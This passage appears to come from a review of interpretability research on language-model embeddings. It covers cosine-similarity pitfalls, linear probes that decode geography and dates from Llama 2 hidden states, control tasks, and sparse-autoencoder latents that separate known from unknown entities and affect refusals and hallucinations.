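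In the most telling control, mwatkins put nothing between the quotation marks, and GPT-J answered "A person who is a member of a group." Group membership therefore seems to be what the model writes when it has no information about the word, not the meaning of a place in the embedding space. But this doesn't explain why the layers remained similar when mwatkins changed the wording of the prompt, and neither the geometry nor the control accounts for the small round objects. Another commenter, Dmitry Vaintrob, noted that the average of a purely random cloud would be much closer to the origin.

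### Why cosine similarity can mislead

That large average directly affects similarity. The vectors (3, 4, 0) and (−4, 3, 0) have a dot product of −12 + 12 + 0 = 0, so their cosine is 0. Adding (0, 0, 10) to both makes the dot product −12 + 12 + 100 = 100 and each length √125. The cosine rises to 100/125 = 0.8, although the difference between the two vectors is unchanged.

More generally, if two vectors have length r and are at right angles to each other, adding a shared component of length m at right angles to both gives them a cosine of

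m² / (r² + m²).

For GPT-J, r is about 1 and m is 1.718, which gives a cosine of 0.75. mwatkins measured an average distance of 1.419 between random pairs of tokens, which also corresponds to a cosine of about 0.75 for vectors of length 2. Two arbitrary tokens in GPT-J would therefore look very similar. Subtracting the centroid from both vectors (centring) reduces their cosine to about 0.

Other models have the same problem in different forms. According to *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), Ethayarajh found in 2019 that average cosines between hidden states approached 1 in the upper layers of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. The paper also reports that Timkey and van Schijndel found in 2021 that a few "rogue dimensions" can dominate the cosine. Centring doesn't fix this. Suppose the third entry is 10 for half the words and −10 for the other half, so its average is already 0. Then (3, 4, 10)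 and (3, 4, −10) have a cosine of (25 − 100)/125 = −0.6, although their first two entries are the same.

One remedy is whitening, which rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, but it can also magnify directions that contain only noise. It helps to check first whether the vectors need it. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) uses the average cosine between pairs of vectors and IsoScore, which measures how evenly the vectors vary across dimensions. Shifting all the vectors by the same amount changes the average cosine but not IsoScore, so a high average cosine may only mean that the vectors need centring.

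Length causes a different kind of error. Cosine ignores length, although it can indicate that a token is undertrained. The dot product, which Khashabi and colleagues used to find the nearest word, favours long vectors. For the vector (1, 0), a word at (1, 0) has a cosine of 1 and a dot product of 1. A word at (2, 2) has a cosine of only 0.71 but a dot product of 2, so the dot product ranks it as nearer. Length also has different meanings in the input and output embedding tables. Unused tokens can have short input vectors, whereas *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that tokens the model is unlikely to generate tend to have long output vectors.

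A word's frequency affects both the length and the direction of its vector. Land and Bartolo's indicators vary with how often a token occurs, so they capture differences among rare words as well as among unused ones. The neighbours of a little-known town may be other rare names simply because training changed all their vectors by similarly small amounts. For frequent words, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues found in a 2022 study, cited in *Rethinking Word Similarity* (2025), that cosines between BERT's vectors understate how similar people judge the words to be.

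### A procedure for comparing vectors

1. Compare like with like. Use vectors from the same table or the same layer, and for hidden states put the same words before every name.
2. Check the vector's length and its distance from the average of known unused tokens. If it resembles them, its neighbours are not evidence of its meaning.
3. Subtract the average of the whole table, look for single entries that dominate the cosine, and report the neighbours both before and after any correction.
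4. Find the neighbours of a random vector, of the token's starting vector, and of real names with a similar frequency. Give little weight to any word that also appears in these lists.
5. Separate spelling from meaning. Mark neighbours that share letters or word fragments with the name, and for hidden states compare the results of a concept lens and a token lens.
6. Train the token again from several starting points and keep the neighbours that recur.
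7. Run the plug-in test with the nearest word, and for an entity compare the results fact by fact.

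## Decoding where places are and when people lived

The words nearest to a city's vector may include the names of its neighbours, but they don't give the city's coordinates. A probe can test for coordinates directly because they are numbers that can be looked up. If a linear probe predicts the latitude of cities it was not trained on, their vectors must contain something related to latitude, though it is harder to say what.

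### A map of the world in Llama 2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a literal map from Meta's Llama 2 models. They ran the names of places, people, works and news stories through each model, saved the hidden state at the last token of each name, and trained a linear probe for every layer. The table gives R² on names that they left out of training, for hidden states taken 60% of the way through the model:

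| Names | Number | What the probe predicted | Llama 2-7B | Llama 2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | coordinates | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | coordinates | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | coordinates | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | release date | 0.788 | 0.885 |
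| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 0.564 | 0.746 |

Probe accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better than linear ones. Asking for the coordinates in the prompt also made little difference, so the model seems to compute a place's location whenever it processes the name. But adding ten random tokens before the name noticeably lowered accuracy.

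These results mostly concern well-known entities. Gurnee and Tegmark dropped places whose Wikipedia page had fewer than 5,000 views in three years, and kept only the 350 most famous people who died in each decade. Accuracy was far lower on the New York list, which contains many obscure schools, churches and bridges.

Gurnee and Tegmark presented the results as evidence in a dispute about whether language models learn only an enormous collection of superficial statistics about text or a coherent representation of the world that the text describes. They concluded that their evidence favoured the second view, and called representations of space and time basic ingredients of a world model.

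They also identified a weakness in this argument. Suppose the model has a separate direction for each country, and a hidden state has a value of 1 in the direction of the right country and 0 in the others. A probe could then compute

predicted latitude = Σ (average latitude of country c) × (value in direction c).

This would give a good score, but the model would represent only which country each place belongs to. The probe would have learned the countries' locations from its training labels.

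To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out at a time. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. This error is 0 for a perfect prediction and 0.5 for a random one. For Llama 2-70B, it rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the place's country was left out of training. The probes put the missing countries in the right direction relative to the others, but at the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence for a real map, because features for regions larger or smaller than a country could produce the same result.

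### The same probes on static vectors

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested the alternative explanation, superficial statistics, by repeating the analysis of the 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures with static word vectors. It represented each name by the average of its words' vectors, such as those for "Caspian" and "Sea", without running the name through a language model. Probes on these averages predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and year of death with 0.42 to 0.57, depending on the kind of word vector.

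To see what a probe could be using, he looked for words whose similarity to place names changes with longitude or latitude. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", and names of western places were closer to American universities such as "Purdue" and "Baylor". Names of southern places were closer to "dengue" and "Madagascar". None of these words is a coordinate, but their similarity to the place names correlated with the coordinates at up to 0.45. He chose the most extreme of 15,923 words, so the list illustrates the mechanism but does not prove it.

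Llama 2-7B did much better than word vectors, with an R² of 0.87 for coordinates in Barenholtz's own run. Part of the reason could be that it identifies which entity a name refers to. The United States has 31 counties called Washington, and averaged word vectors don't distinguish them. Barenholtz therefore added Wikipedia2Vec's entity vectors, one for each Wikipedia article, which exist for 89% of the places and 63% of the figures. The next table compares all the methods, including Pythia-2.8B, a smaller open language model, on the test items that have an entity vector (5,984 places and 4,707 figures).

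| Representation | Places: R², latitude / longitude | Places: median error | Figures: R² | Figures: median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, word average | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| fastText, word average | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 km | 0.62 | 160 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, word average | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
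| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama 2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

For year of death, the difference in R² between entity vectors and Llama 2-7B is within the margin of error. For coordinates, entity vectors have about the same R² as Pythia, which Barenholtz describes as a match, but Pythia's median error is half as large. R² depends on squared errors, so placing a few locations on the wrong continent can lower it substantially even when many other predictions are accurate. Both language models' typical predictions are clearly closer to the truth than those from any static vector.

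The comparison with entity vectors also favors the static vectors. Each entity vector represents an entity that has already been identified, whereas a language model has to infer the entity from its name. Wikipedia2Vec also learned from Wikipedia, the source of the place names. Barenholtz acknowledges both points and uses entity vectors to show that fixed associations can perform this well, not as a fair comparison with language models. Places without an entity vector were harder for every method, and the R² of Llama 2-7B on them fell to about 0.70.

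No further layers process an entity vector, so whatever the probe uses must be in the vector itself, apart from the geography the probe learns from its labels. In Llama 2-7B, much of the information is not in the input embeddings. Averaging the input embeddings of a name's tokens gave an R² of only 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, about the same as static word vectors, but both values had reached 0.88 by layer 24. The layers in between must have added the missing information by using the name to retrieve what their parameters store about the place. Vector size explains little of the improvement, because reducing the hidden states to 300 numbers, the size of the static vectors, lowered R² by only 0.01 to 0.02.

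### High scores without order within countries

A small example shows why a high R² does not imply a map. Suppose one country has towns at latitudes 10 and 12, and another has towns at 50 and 52. The mean latitude is 31, so the total variance is 21² + 19² + 19² + 21² = 1,604. A probe that only recognizes the country predicts 11 for both towns in the first and 51 for both in the second. Each prediction is off by 1, so the squared errors add up to 4 and

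R² = 1 − 4/1,604 ≈ 0.998.

This score is almost perfect, although the probe's predictions don't show which town in either country is further north. A second probe that predicts 5, 7, 45 and 47 puts both pairs in the right order, but every prediction is off by 5, so its R² is lower, at 1 − 100/1,604 ≈ 0.938.

Real places behave in much the same way. Barenholtz found that predicting that each place lies at the average position of its true country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than Llama 2-7B. When he replaced each of Llama's predictions with its average prediction for the place's country, R² for latitude rose from 0.88 to 0.93, even though this discarded all order within countries. Knowing a person's century gives an R² of almost 1 for year of death, because the dates span nearly 2,800 years.

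To measure that order separately, he subtracted each country's average from both the predicted and the true coordinates and correlated the remainders. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions reproduce the layout of places within countries, and a correlation of 0 would mean they carry no information about it. For latitude, the correlation was 0.06 with GloVe, 0.20 with Pythia and 0.35 with Llama 2-7B. Among places that have an entity vector, it was 0.25 with that vector and 0.36 with Llama. No method put people in a meaningful order within centuries, where the correlations were at most 0.14.

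Barenholtz concludes that most of the language models' advantage consists of sorting places into the right country and people into the right century. However, another of his analyses suggests Llama encodes more about positions within countries than these correlations indicate. He removed from the hidden states everything a linear map could predict from a place's country, then trained a new probe on the rest. R² fell to about zero, as expected, but the correlation within countries rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. This is probably because a probe for the whole world mainly learns to separate countries, since differences between them account for nearly all the variance, and its errors in doing so scramble the predicted positions of towns within each country.

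This higher correlation assumes that the country is already known, because the removal step uses the true country label of every test place. Still, it shows that the hidden states contain a moderate amount of information about where in a country a place lies. Static vectors contain only some of this information. When Barenholtz also removed what static vectors could predict beyond country membership, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39, compared with 0.54 and 0.52 after removing an equal amount of variance at random.

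Runge and Hovy found a similar difference between coarse and fine information in entity vectors. Probes on Wikipedia2Vec scored 89.4 out of 100 at identifying a person's century of birth from five options, but only 37.4 at identifying the decade from 20. The decade score is still well above the 5 expected from guessing. It is also above the roughly 10 expected from knowing only the century, if the 20 decades were consecutive and so covered two centuries.

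Coarse sorting is weak evidence for an internal map. But a village's country is a fact about the village, so a vector that encodes it contains information about the entity beyond its name.

### Leaving out whole continents

A random split between training and test data puts places from every country in both, so the probe can learn each country's position. Barenholtz also trained probes on four continents and tested them on the fifth. Every method did worse than always guessing the average, which gives a negative R². For Llama 2-7B, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, while both were 0.89 with random splits.

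Some of these failures are weak evidence about the model. With the Americas left out, the training data contained hardly any places at American longitudes, so the probe had to extrapolate. Longitude also jumps from 180 to −180 degrees in the Pacific, which no linear probe can represent. Europe is a better test because its latitudes also occur in Asia and North America, so a direction that encoded latitude the same way everywhere should have worked there too. But Llama's median error for European latitudes was 34 degrees, compared with 3 degrees for the whole world with random splits.

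Gurnee and Tegmark's probes did much better than chance when only a country was left out, perhaps because a missing country usually has neighbours in the training data. If Portuguese towns share features with Spanish ones, a probe trained without Portuguese examples will still put them near Spain. Leaving out a continent removes these neighbours as well. Together, the two results suggest that the hidden states encode which places are near each other more consistently than they encode a single north–south axis.

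For historical figures, the language models did have an advantage. Barenholtz divided the years of death into five periods and left out one at a time. Llama 2-7B had an overall R² of 0.19, compared with −0.11 for GloVe and −0.27 for entity vectors. Llama's probe could estimate dates that fell between the training periods, but not dates after them. With the years 1600 to 1814 left out, its median error was 97 years, about the same as the 101 years with random splits. With everything after 1814 left out, the median error was 337 years.

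### Why text produces maps

Statistics about words and a map of the world need not be competing explanations. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show how the first can produce the second. They start from how often two words occur near each other in text, compared with how often they would by chance:

M(i, j) ≈ log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))].

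Here P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j appear close together, and P(i) and P(j) are their separate probabilities. Methods such as word2vec learn vectors whose dot products approximate these values. Karkada and colleagues assume that, for place names, M depends only on the distance between the places. In the simplest case, M falls by the same factor with every additional kilometre.

Suppose three towns lie at equal distances along a road, and M halves with every step:

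| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

Multiplying this table by the list (1, 0, −1) gives (0.75, 0, −0.75), which is the same list scaled by 0.75, so the list is an eigenvector of the table. Vectors with these dot products therefore have a component proportional to (1, 0, −1), with values of 0.61 for A, 0 for B and −0.61 for C. These values are the towns' positions along the road, up to a scale factor, even though the table contains only word counts. A linear probe can use them directly.

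With many places, the components become waves across the map. The largest vary slowly, for example from one coast to the other, and the smaller ones vary over shorter distances. A linear probe approximates a coordinate by adding these waves together. Karkada and colleagues prove an upper limit on the squared error for a two-dimensional map under idealized conditions. The limit shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√r, where r is the number of components, so halving it takes about four times as many components. It is therefore easier to get a rough map from word counts than a precise one, which fits the blurred map that Barenholtz obtained from static vectors.

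They compared the theory with vectors for the 48 contiguous US states taken from word embeddings trained on Wikipedia, a text embedding model and the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B. The largest patterns resembled those predicted from distance alone. However, they judged the resemblance by eye, and they left out Gemma's strongest pattern because it reflected whether a state's name had two tokens, as "West Virginia" does.

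Vectors can form this geometry even when the names they represent never appear together. Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between month names from their Wikipedia statistics, and the month vectors still formed a circle in the right order. Words such as "ski" and "beach" occur more often with some months than others, so they also carry information about the time of year. By the same argument, a town's vector could reflect its location even if no text mentions it alongside a nearby town, as long as the text mentions the local climate or language.

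The theory's main assumption is only approximately true. Two towns on opposite sides of a border probably share less vocabulary than two towns the same distance apart in one country, and Barenholtz's results suggest that this grouping by country is strong. Events also distort the timeline, where the years of the two world wars form kinks because Wikipedia has so many articles about them. The proofs apply to word embeddings, and Karkada and colleagues leave open how a language model changes the geometry when it processes a name in context.

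### Finding a direction from two pairs of places

One way to stop a probe from learning the positions of countries is to give it almost no labels. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) used this approach on commercial models that turn a text into a single vector. In the simplest version, the researcher picks a place p at one extreme and a place q at the other and subtracts their vectors. The score of any other place c is then

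score(c) = cos(c, p − q).

With several pairs, the differences are added to give one direction. With only two pairs, scores from a Google model correlated at 0.80 with the latitude of a set of famous places and at 0.94 with their longitude. Two pairs contain too little information to locate dozens of countries, so the geographic direction must already have been in the vectors. This is the best answer to the concern that the geographic information comes from the probe.

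The correlations are weaker evidence of a detailed map. Feuerstein and colleagues report no order within countries and no comparison with static vectors, so coarse sorting could explain the results. In a second test of longitude, they added the country to each name, as in "Manhattan, United States", which supplied much of the answer. The Statue of Liberty also ended up far from its real position. They suggest that its many replicas could be responsible, or the ordinary words "statue" and "liberty". The second explanation would mean that the model failed to identify the entity.

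Feuerstein and colleagues applied the same method to dates, using whole texts instead of names. Using three pairs of speeches to define the direction, they put the State of the Union addresses of 1988 to 2019 in roughly the right order with a model from Voyage AI. The share of pairs of addresses in the right order exceeded the share in the wrong order by 0.79. On daily news from 2020 to 2025, the method could order days between the examples that defined the direction, but it was unreliable outside that range. They attribute this to gradual changes in what the news is about, and conclude that the direction reflects the events of one period rather than time in general.

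### Does the model use this information?

None of these tests shows whether the model itself uses the information, and a comparison with static vectors can't show it either, because static vectors have no behaviour to change. To investigate this, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for individual neurons in the model's feed-forward networks whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. One such neuron in Llama 2-7B had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. When they fixed its activation at different values while the model completed a sentence like "… was written in 19", the most probable decade changed. They ran the same test on nine random neurons for comparison.

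They also switched off neurons that correlated with location and looked for the words whose prediction worsened most. For one neuron, the most affected word was "Europe", in a sentence describing Mount Etna as one of the continent's tallest active volcanoes. The loss on that word rose by 1.97, so its probability fell to about a seventh of its original value, assuming natural logarithms. For another neuron, most of the worst-affected words were codes for climate types.

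These interventions show that the model uses information related to place and time, which decoding scores cannot show. But "Europe" and a climate type are also coarse categories, so the experiments do not establish that the model uses coordinates, for instance to work out which of two towns is further north.

### Control tasks for entities

The concern that a probe can learn the answer by itself is older than these studies. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training a second probe on labels that have no connection with the property of interest. In their main example, the real task was to predict whether a word is a noun, a verb or another part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn such labels only by memorizing them.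 They defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The network could memorize almost any labelling, so its high accuracy on the real task was weak evidence about what the vectors encode.

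*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in a text but always has one label in the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly a probe can encode the labels, which avoids some of the tuning that selectivity requires. Control tasks are still common, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents them as a baseline for probes.

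Control tasks need a change to be useful for entities. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, most test words also appeared in the training text, so a probe could do well by memorizing their random labels. In a test on places, every test place is new. If each place had its own random latitude, no probe could predict it, so even a probe that only recognized countries would appear highly selective.

The random labels should therefore be assigned according to the groups that might explain the score. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two such controls for hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning, where a state's position in the chain could explain a probe's success. The first gives all states at the same position one random label. The second shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. For places, the first control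 would assign each country a random latitude. If a probe predicted these values for new towns as well as it predicts real latitudes, country membership alone could explain its accuracy. The second would shuffle the real latitudes among the towns of each country. If a probe ordered towns better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, it would be using information about the towns themselves.

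Controls of this kind matter for other properties too. Runge and Hovy used probes to predict which of two places has the larger area, and BERT-Large vectors scored 76.1 on random pairs and 70.8 on pairs of the same type. Part of the higher score came from size differences between types, such as countries being larger than villages. Even in the matched pairs, the larger place often had more links in Wikipedia, so a vector that encoded only fame could still have scored fairly well.

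### What a convincing probe needs

A convincing study of an entity's vector would first probe static vectors for the same entities, both for the words of the name and for the identified entity. Barenholtz recommends this for every decoding result, along with a description of the kind of advantage the language model has. The results should include how well the probe orders entities within countries or centuries, and its typical errors in kilometres or years, which can't be read from R². Any whole groups left out of training should lie within the range of the training data, as European latitudes do.

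Barenholtz also suggests testing items whose location differs from what their names and associations imply. Paris, Texas, is one candidate. Whether a probe places it in France or Texas would show whether the probe is responding to the name or the entity. Finally, the researcher could move a town's hidden state in the direction the probe associates with north, and check whether the model's answers place the town farther north by a corresponding distance.

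A trained token is harder to probe, because one token gives only one vector and a probe needs thousands of examples. A researcher could train the probe on the hidden states of ordinary place names and apply it to the hidden state at the new token. For the Austral Tower, this might show whether the decoded location is closer to Montevideo or to Paris, which would help show how much the article's comparisons with the Eiffel Tower had affected the vector. The probe probably couldn't distinguish Montevideo from Buenos Aires, because the two cities are only about 200 km apart and, even for well-known places, half of the predictions from Llama 2-7B were wrong by more than 750 km.

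## Names a model recognises and names it does not

A probe for latitude returns a number for any name, even if the model has no facts about the place. Similarly, a model can always answer a question with a plausible city or date. Researchers have therefore looked for signals in the hidden states that separate names the model can recall facts about from names it can't. The clearest signals appear at the last token of a name, where the model also gathers the facts.

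### From the pieces of a name to an answer

Morand and colleagues had models write out a name from the hidden state of its last token. Variations on this test show what the layers add to the tokens' input embeddings. Phi-2, an open Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, reproduced 33% of names from the input embedding of the last token alone. Some names have only one token, and others are easy to guess from their ending. Averaging the input embeddings of all the tokens raised the figure to 51%, although averaging loses the tokens' order, and the model turned "ITALY" into "YALIT". The last token's hidden state from a middle layer reached 64%, so it must contain more than a mixture of the input embeddings.

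Some of the failures kept part of the meaning. Phi-2 wrote "Yangon" for "Rangoon", another name for the same city, and "Bjorn Dæhlie" for "Ole Einar Bjorndalen", a different Norwegian skier. In the second case, the vector apparently encoded the nationality and roughly the sport, but not the specific person.

Morand and colleagues also removed the output of one attention or feed-forward step at a time. Apart from those in the first layer, no single removal noticeably changed the final hidden state. They conclude that the model builds its representation of an entity gradually and with a lot of redundancy, so there is no one layer at which it is complete.

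The last token seems to encode facts about the entity better than the spelling of its name. Morand and colleagues fitted a linear map from the hidden states of landmarks to those of their countries, using only landmarks whose country the model could already name. With 50 training examples, the map gave the right country for 74% of new landmarks. Averaging the hidden states over all the tokens of a landmark's name made the model better at writing out names but made the map worse at finding countries.

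In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) traced what happens next in Google's Gemma 2 models. They ran a prompt naming an entity the model had no facts about, replaced one hidden state or the output of one attention head with its counterpart from a prompt about a familiar entity, and measured how far the prediction moved towards the familiar entity's answer. This method, activation patching, showed that early heads merge the name into its last token. Later heads copy attributes from that token to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The later heads attended much more strongly to familiar names than to unfamiliar ones.

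### Facts that a linear map can read

If the later heads only copy attributes, the attributes must already be in the hidden state at the name. A network could instead give each entity an arbitrary vector and store all the facts in the weights of its layers, using the vector to look them up. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) compares these two designs mathematically and in small networks.

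For example, a vector with four entries could encode a person's birthplace in the first two and their occupation in the last two. London is (1, 0) and Paris (0, 1), while physicist is (1, 0) and painter (0, 1), so a painter born in London has the vector (1, 0, 0, 1). When a question is about birthplace, the feed-forward network subtracts 10 from the last two entries and replaces negative numbers with zero. This leaves (1, 0, 0, 0), which means London. The network contains only a rule for selecting the right part of a vector, and no facts about the painter.

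Ravfogel and colleagues prove that this design can store one answer for each of R relations and N subjects in vectors with

d = 6R log N + 1

entries. Doubling the number of subjects therefore adds only a fixed number of entries to each vector, although every new subject still needs a vector of its own.

In one set of experiments, one-layer networks learned random facts about 4,096 subjects. With 16 relations, networks with trainable embeddings needed 128-dimensional embeddings to learn every fact, while networks with fixed random embeddings needed 512 dimensions. A separate linear map for each relation could recover the answers almost perfectly from the trained embeddings, but could recover nothing from the fixed ones, because those networks had to store the facts in their layers.

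Ravfogel and colleagues then froze a trained network, made up new random facts, and used the linear maps to calculate subject vectors that encoded them. The frozen network correctly answered a substantial share of questions about the new facts. So frozen layers can use new facts put into an input embedding, at least in a small network trained to work this way. The Austral Tower's training may have failed to find such a vector, or Llama may have no simple rule of this kind for reading one.

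This design needs much more storage for questions with several steps, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" With 10 relations, there are 100 possible two-step questions about each person and 1,000 three-step ones. To answer them directly, the model must either store an answer for every chain of relations in each person's vector or store the facts about all the subjects in its layers. It can avoid this by writing out the intermediate answer, because the wife's name has its own vector, which stores who her mother is.

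Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for linearly readable facts in five pretrained language models. For each relation, they trained a map from the hidden state s at the last token of a name to the row D for the answer's first token in the model's output table, with the loss

1 − cos(Ws + b, D).

They then ranked every token in the vocabulary by its closeness to the map's prediction for each new name. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right token, so ranks of 1, 2 and 4 would give (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3 ≈ 0.58. At the best layer, the score was 0.69 for people, 0.58 for companies, 0.56 for buildings, 0.55 for programming languages and 0.44 for films.

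They had used a language model to help compile these facts, so they repeated the test on T-REx, a benchmark that links Wikipedia text to a database of facts. In three models, the right token ranked first in 53–55% of cases, compared with 14–18% for always choosing the most common answer. This test covered only facts the models could already recall.

The results conflict with *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez and colleagues, 2024). According to Ravfogel and colleagues, that earlier study found that a linear map could often take a subject to the hidden state from which the model produces its answer, but reported no linear map to the output row itself. It estimated each map from a few examples, using the rate at which each number in the result changes with each number in the subject's vector. Ravfogel and colleagues attribute the difference to their cosine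 loss and to having more examples for each relation. Both findings could be correct, since a few examples may not be enough to estimate a map that exists.

A more serious concern is how much of the score comes from the name. For people, the score was already 0.44 at the input embedding of the last token, which is usually a surname or part of one and can suggest a language or a country. The rise from 0.44 to 0.69 is better evidence that the model has retrieved facts about the person. Ravfogel and colleagues also acknowledge that the tests on pretrained models are correlational. They showed only for the small networks that the layers use this structure.

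Relations also differ in how well a linear map fits them. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fitted linear maps for 28 relations in four models, with the hidden state just before the answer as the target. For facts the models got right, the map led to the same first token as the full model in 53–56% of cases on average, compared with about 20% for always giving the model's most common answer. A linear map is a useful but incomplete approximation of how a model recalls facts.

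### A latent for known names and a latent for unknown ones

Ferrando and colleagues looked for a signal of whether the model has any facts to recall. Their tool was the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild a hidden state from a few parts. It first converts the hidden state x into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then approximates x by a weighted sum:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b.

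Each number aⱼ is a latent, each dⱼ is its direction, and b is a constant vector. Training reduces the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty for every nonzero latent. The autoencoder therefore learns to approximate each hidden state with only a few directions. Researchers can often tell what a direction represents by looking at the texts that activate its latent.

To find latents related to knowledge, Ferrando and colleagues took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had the model complete statements about them. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two attributes right, labelled it unknown if the model got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. Some labels are wrong, because a model can guess an attribute correctly without having learned anything about the entity, or get the tested attributes wrong despite having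 learned others.

They then measured how often each latent was active at the last token of a name:

separation score = share of known names − share of unknown names.

A latent that is active for 90% of known players and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.85, the difference between the two. For latents that detect unknown names, the score is the unknown share minus the known share. To find a signal that works for all kinds of entities, the researchers took each latent's lowest score across the four types and chose the latent whose lowest score was highest. For example, a latent that scores 0.7 for all four types would be a better choice than one that scores 0.95 for players, films and cities but 0.2 for songs. They also excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of random tokens.

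The latents that best separated recognised names from unrecognised ones were in the middle layers, with scores levelling off from about the ninth layer of Gemma 2 2B. One latent was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Each altered name is very similar in spelling to the real one, so the latents are not simply responding to ordinary or unusual words. Ferrando and colleagues found similar results in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

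### Strengthening and removing the signal

To find out whether the model uses these signals, Ferrando and colleagues added a multiple of a latent's direction to the hidden states of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B,

x′ = x + αdⱼ,

at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. They tested this on 100 questions about unknown entities, some of which the model normally refused to answer for lack of information. When they strengthened the unknown latent, refusals rose to almost 100% for all four types of entity. The model also refused to answer a question about a well-known basketball player.

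Strengthening the known latent had a weaker effect, reducing refusals only slightly. But it could make the model invent facts. When asked about a made-up player named Wilson Brown, the unmodified model refused to answer, while the steered model gave a false answer.

The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states themselves, which is a drastic change. Ferrando and colleagues steered with ten random latents at the same strength for comparison. A better check is their opposite experiment, in which they altered the model's weights so that no layer could write anything in the unknown direction. If d is that direction with length 1, each weight matrix W becomes

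W − W dᵀd.

Refusals fell sharply. This intervention adds nothing artificial to the hidden states, so it is stronger evidence that the model normally relies on this direction when it refuses. The effects in the two larger models were similar but weaker.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before Google trained it to act as an assistant, and the base model does not tend to refuse in this way. Ferrando and colleagues infer that the later training used a signal that already existed. The signal also affects recall directly. Strengthening the unknown latent made the heads that copy attributes attend less to the name, even a famous one, and strengthening the known latent made them attend more. The model may therefore fail to retrieve facts it has stored if it doesn't recognise the name.

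Asking the model directly whether it knows an entity is less informative than reading its hidden state, which can contain a usable signal that the model's answer does not reflect. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma "Are you sure you know" this player or film, it leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown entities, and strengthening the latents changed this only a little.

A model may also recognise an entity but be unable to answer a particular question about it. In a separate test, Ferrando and colleagues kept only questions that the model had tried to answer and looked at the hidden state just before its reply. One latent tended to be more active before wrong answers. In ordinary text, it was active on statements such as one saying that a fire's cause "remains under investigation". Given one right and one wrong answer chosen at random, the latent was more active before the wrong one about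 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, which is too weak a signal to identify individual errors reliably.

### Why unknown names still get answers

Later work qualifies the picture of a model that recognises an unfamiliar name and refuses. Lu and colleagues accept that detecting a lack of knowledge causes many refusals, and cite *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and colleagues, as further evidence. But they found that names no model should know often fail to cause a refusal. Their benchmark, SyntHal, has 15 relations with 200 invented subjects each. A search of Wikipedia and Wikidata found possible real matches for only five of the 3,000. Since there is no right answer, they counted any specific answer as a hallucination:

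| Question | Linearity of the relation | A model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the CEO of Dalete Systems? | 0.62 | Golan Vekstein |
| Which constellation is Bolo-03459 part of? | 0.92 | Scorpius |
| What country is Tedoso Hall in? | 0.94 | United States |

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused 79.5% of the questions, but a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters refused 32.1%, so a larger model does not necessarily refuse more often.

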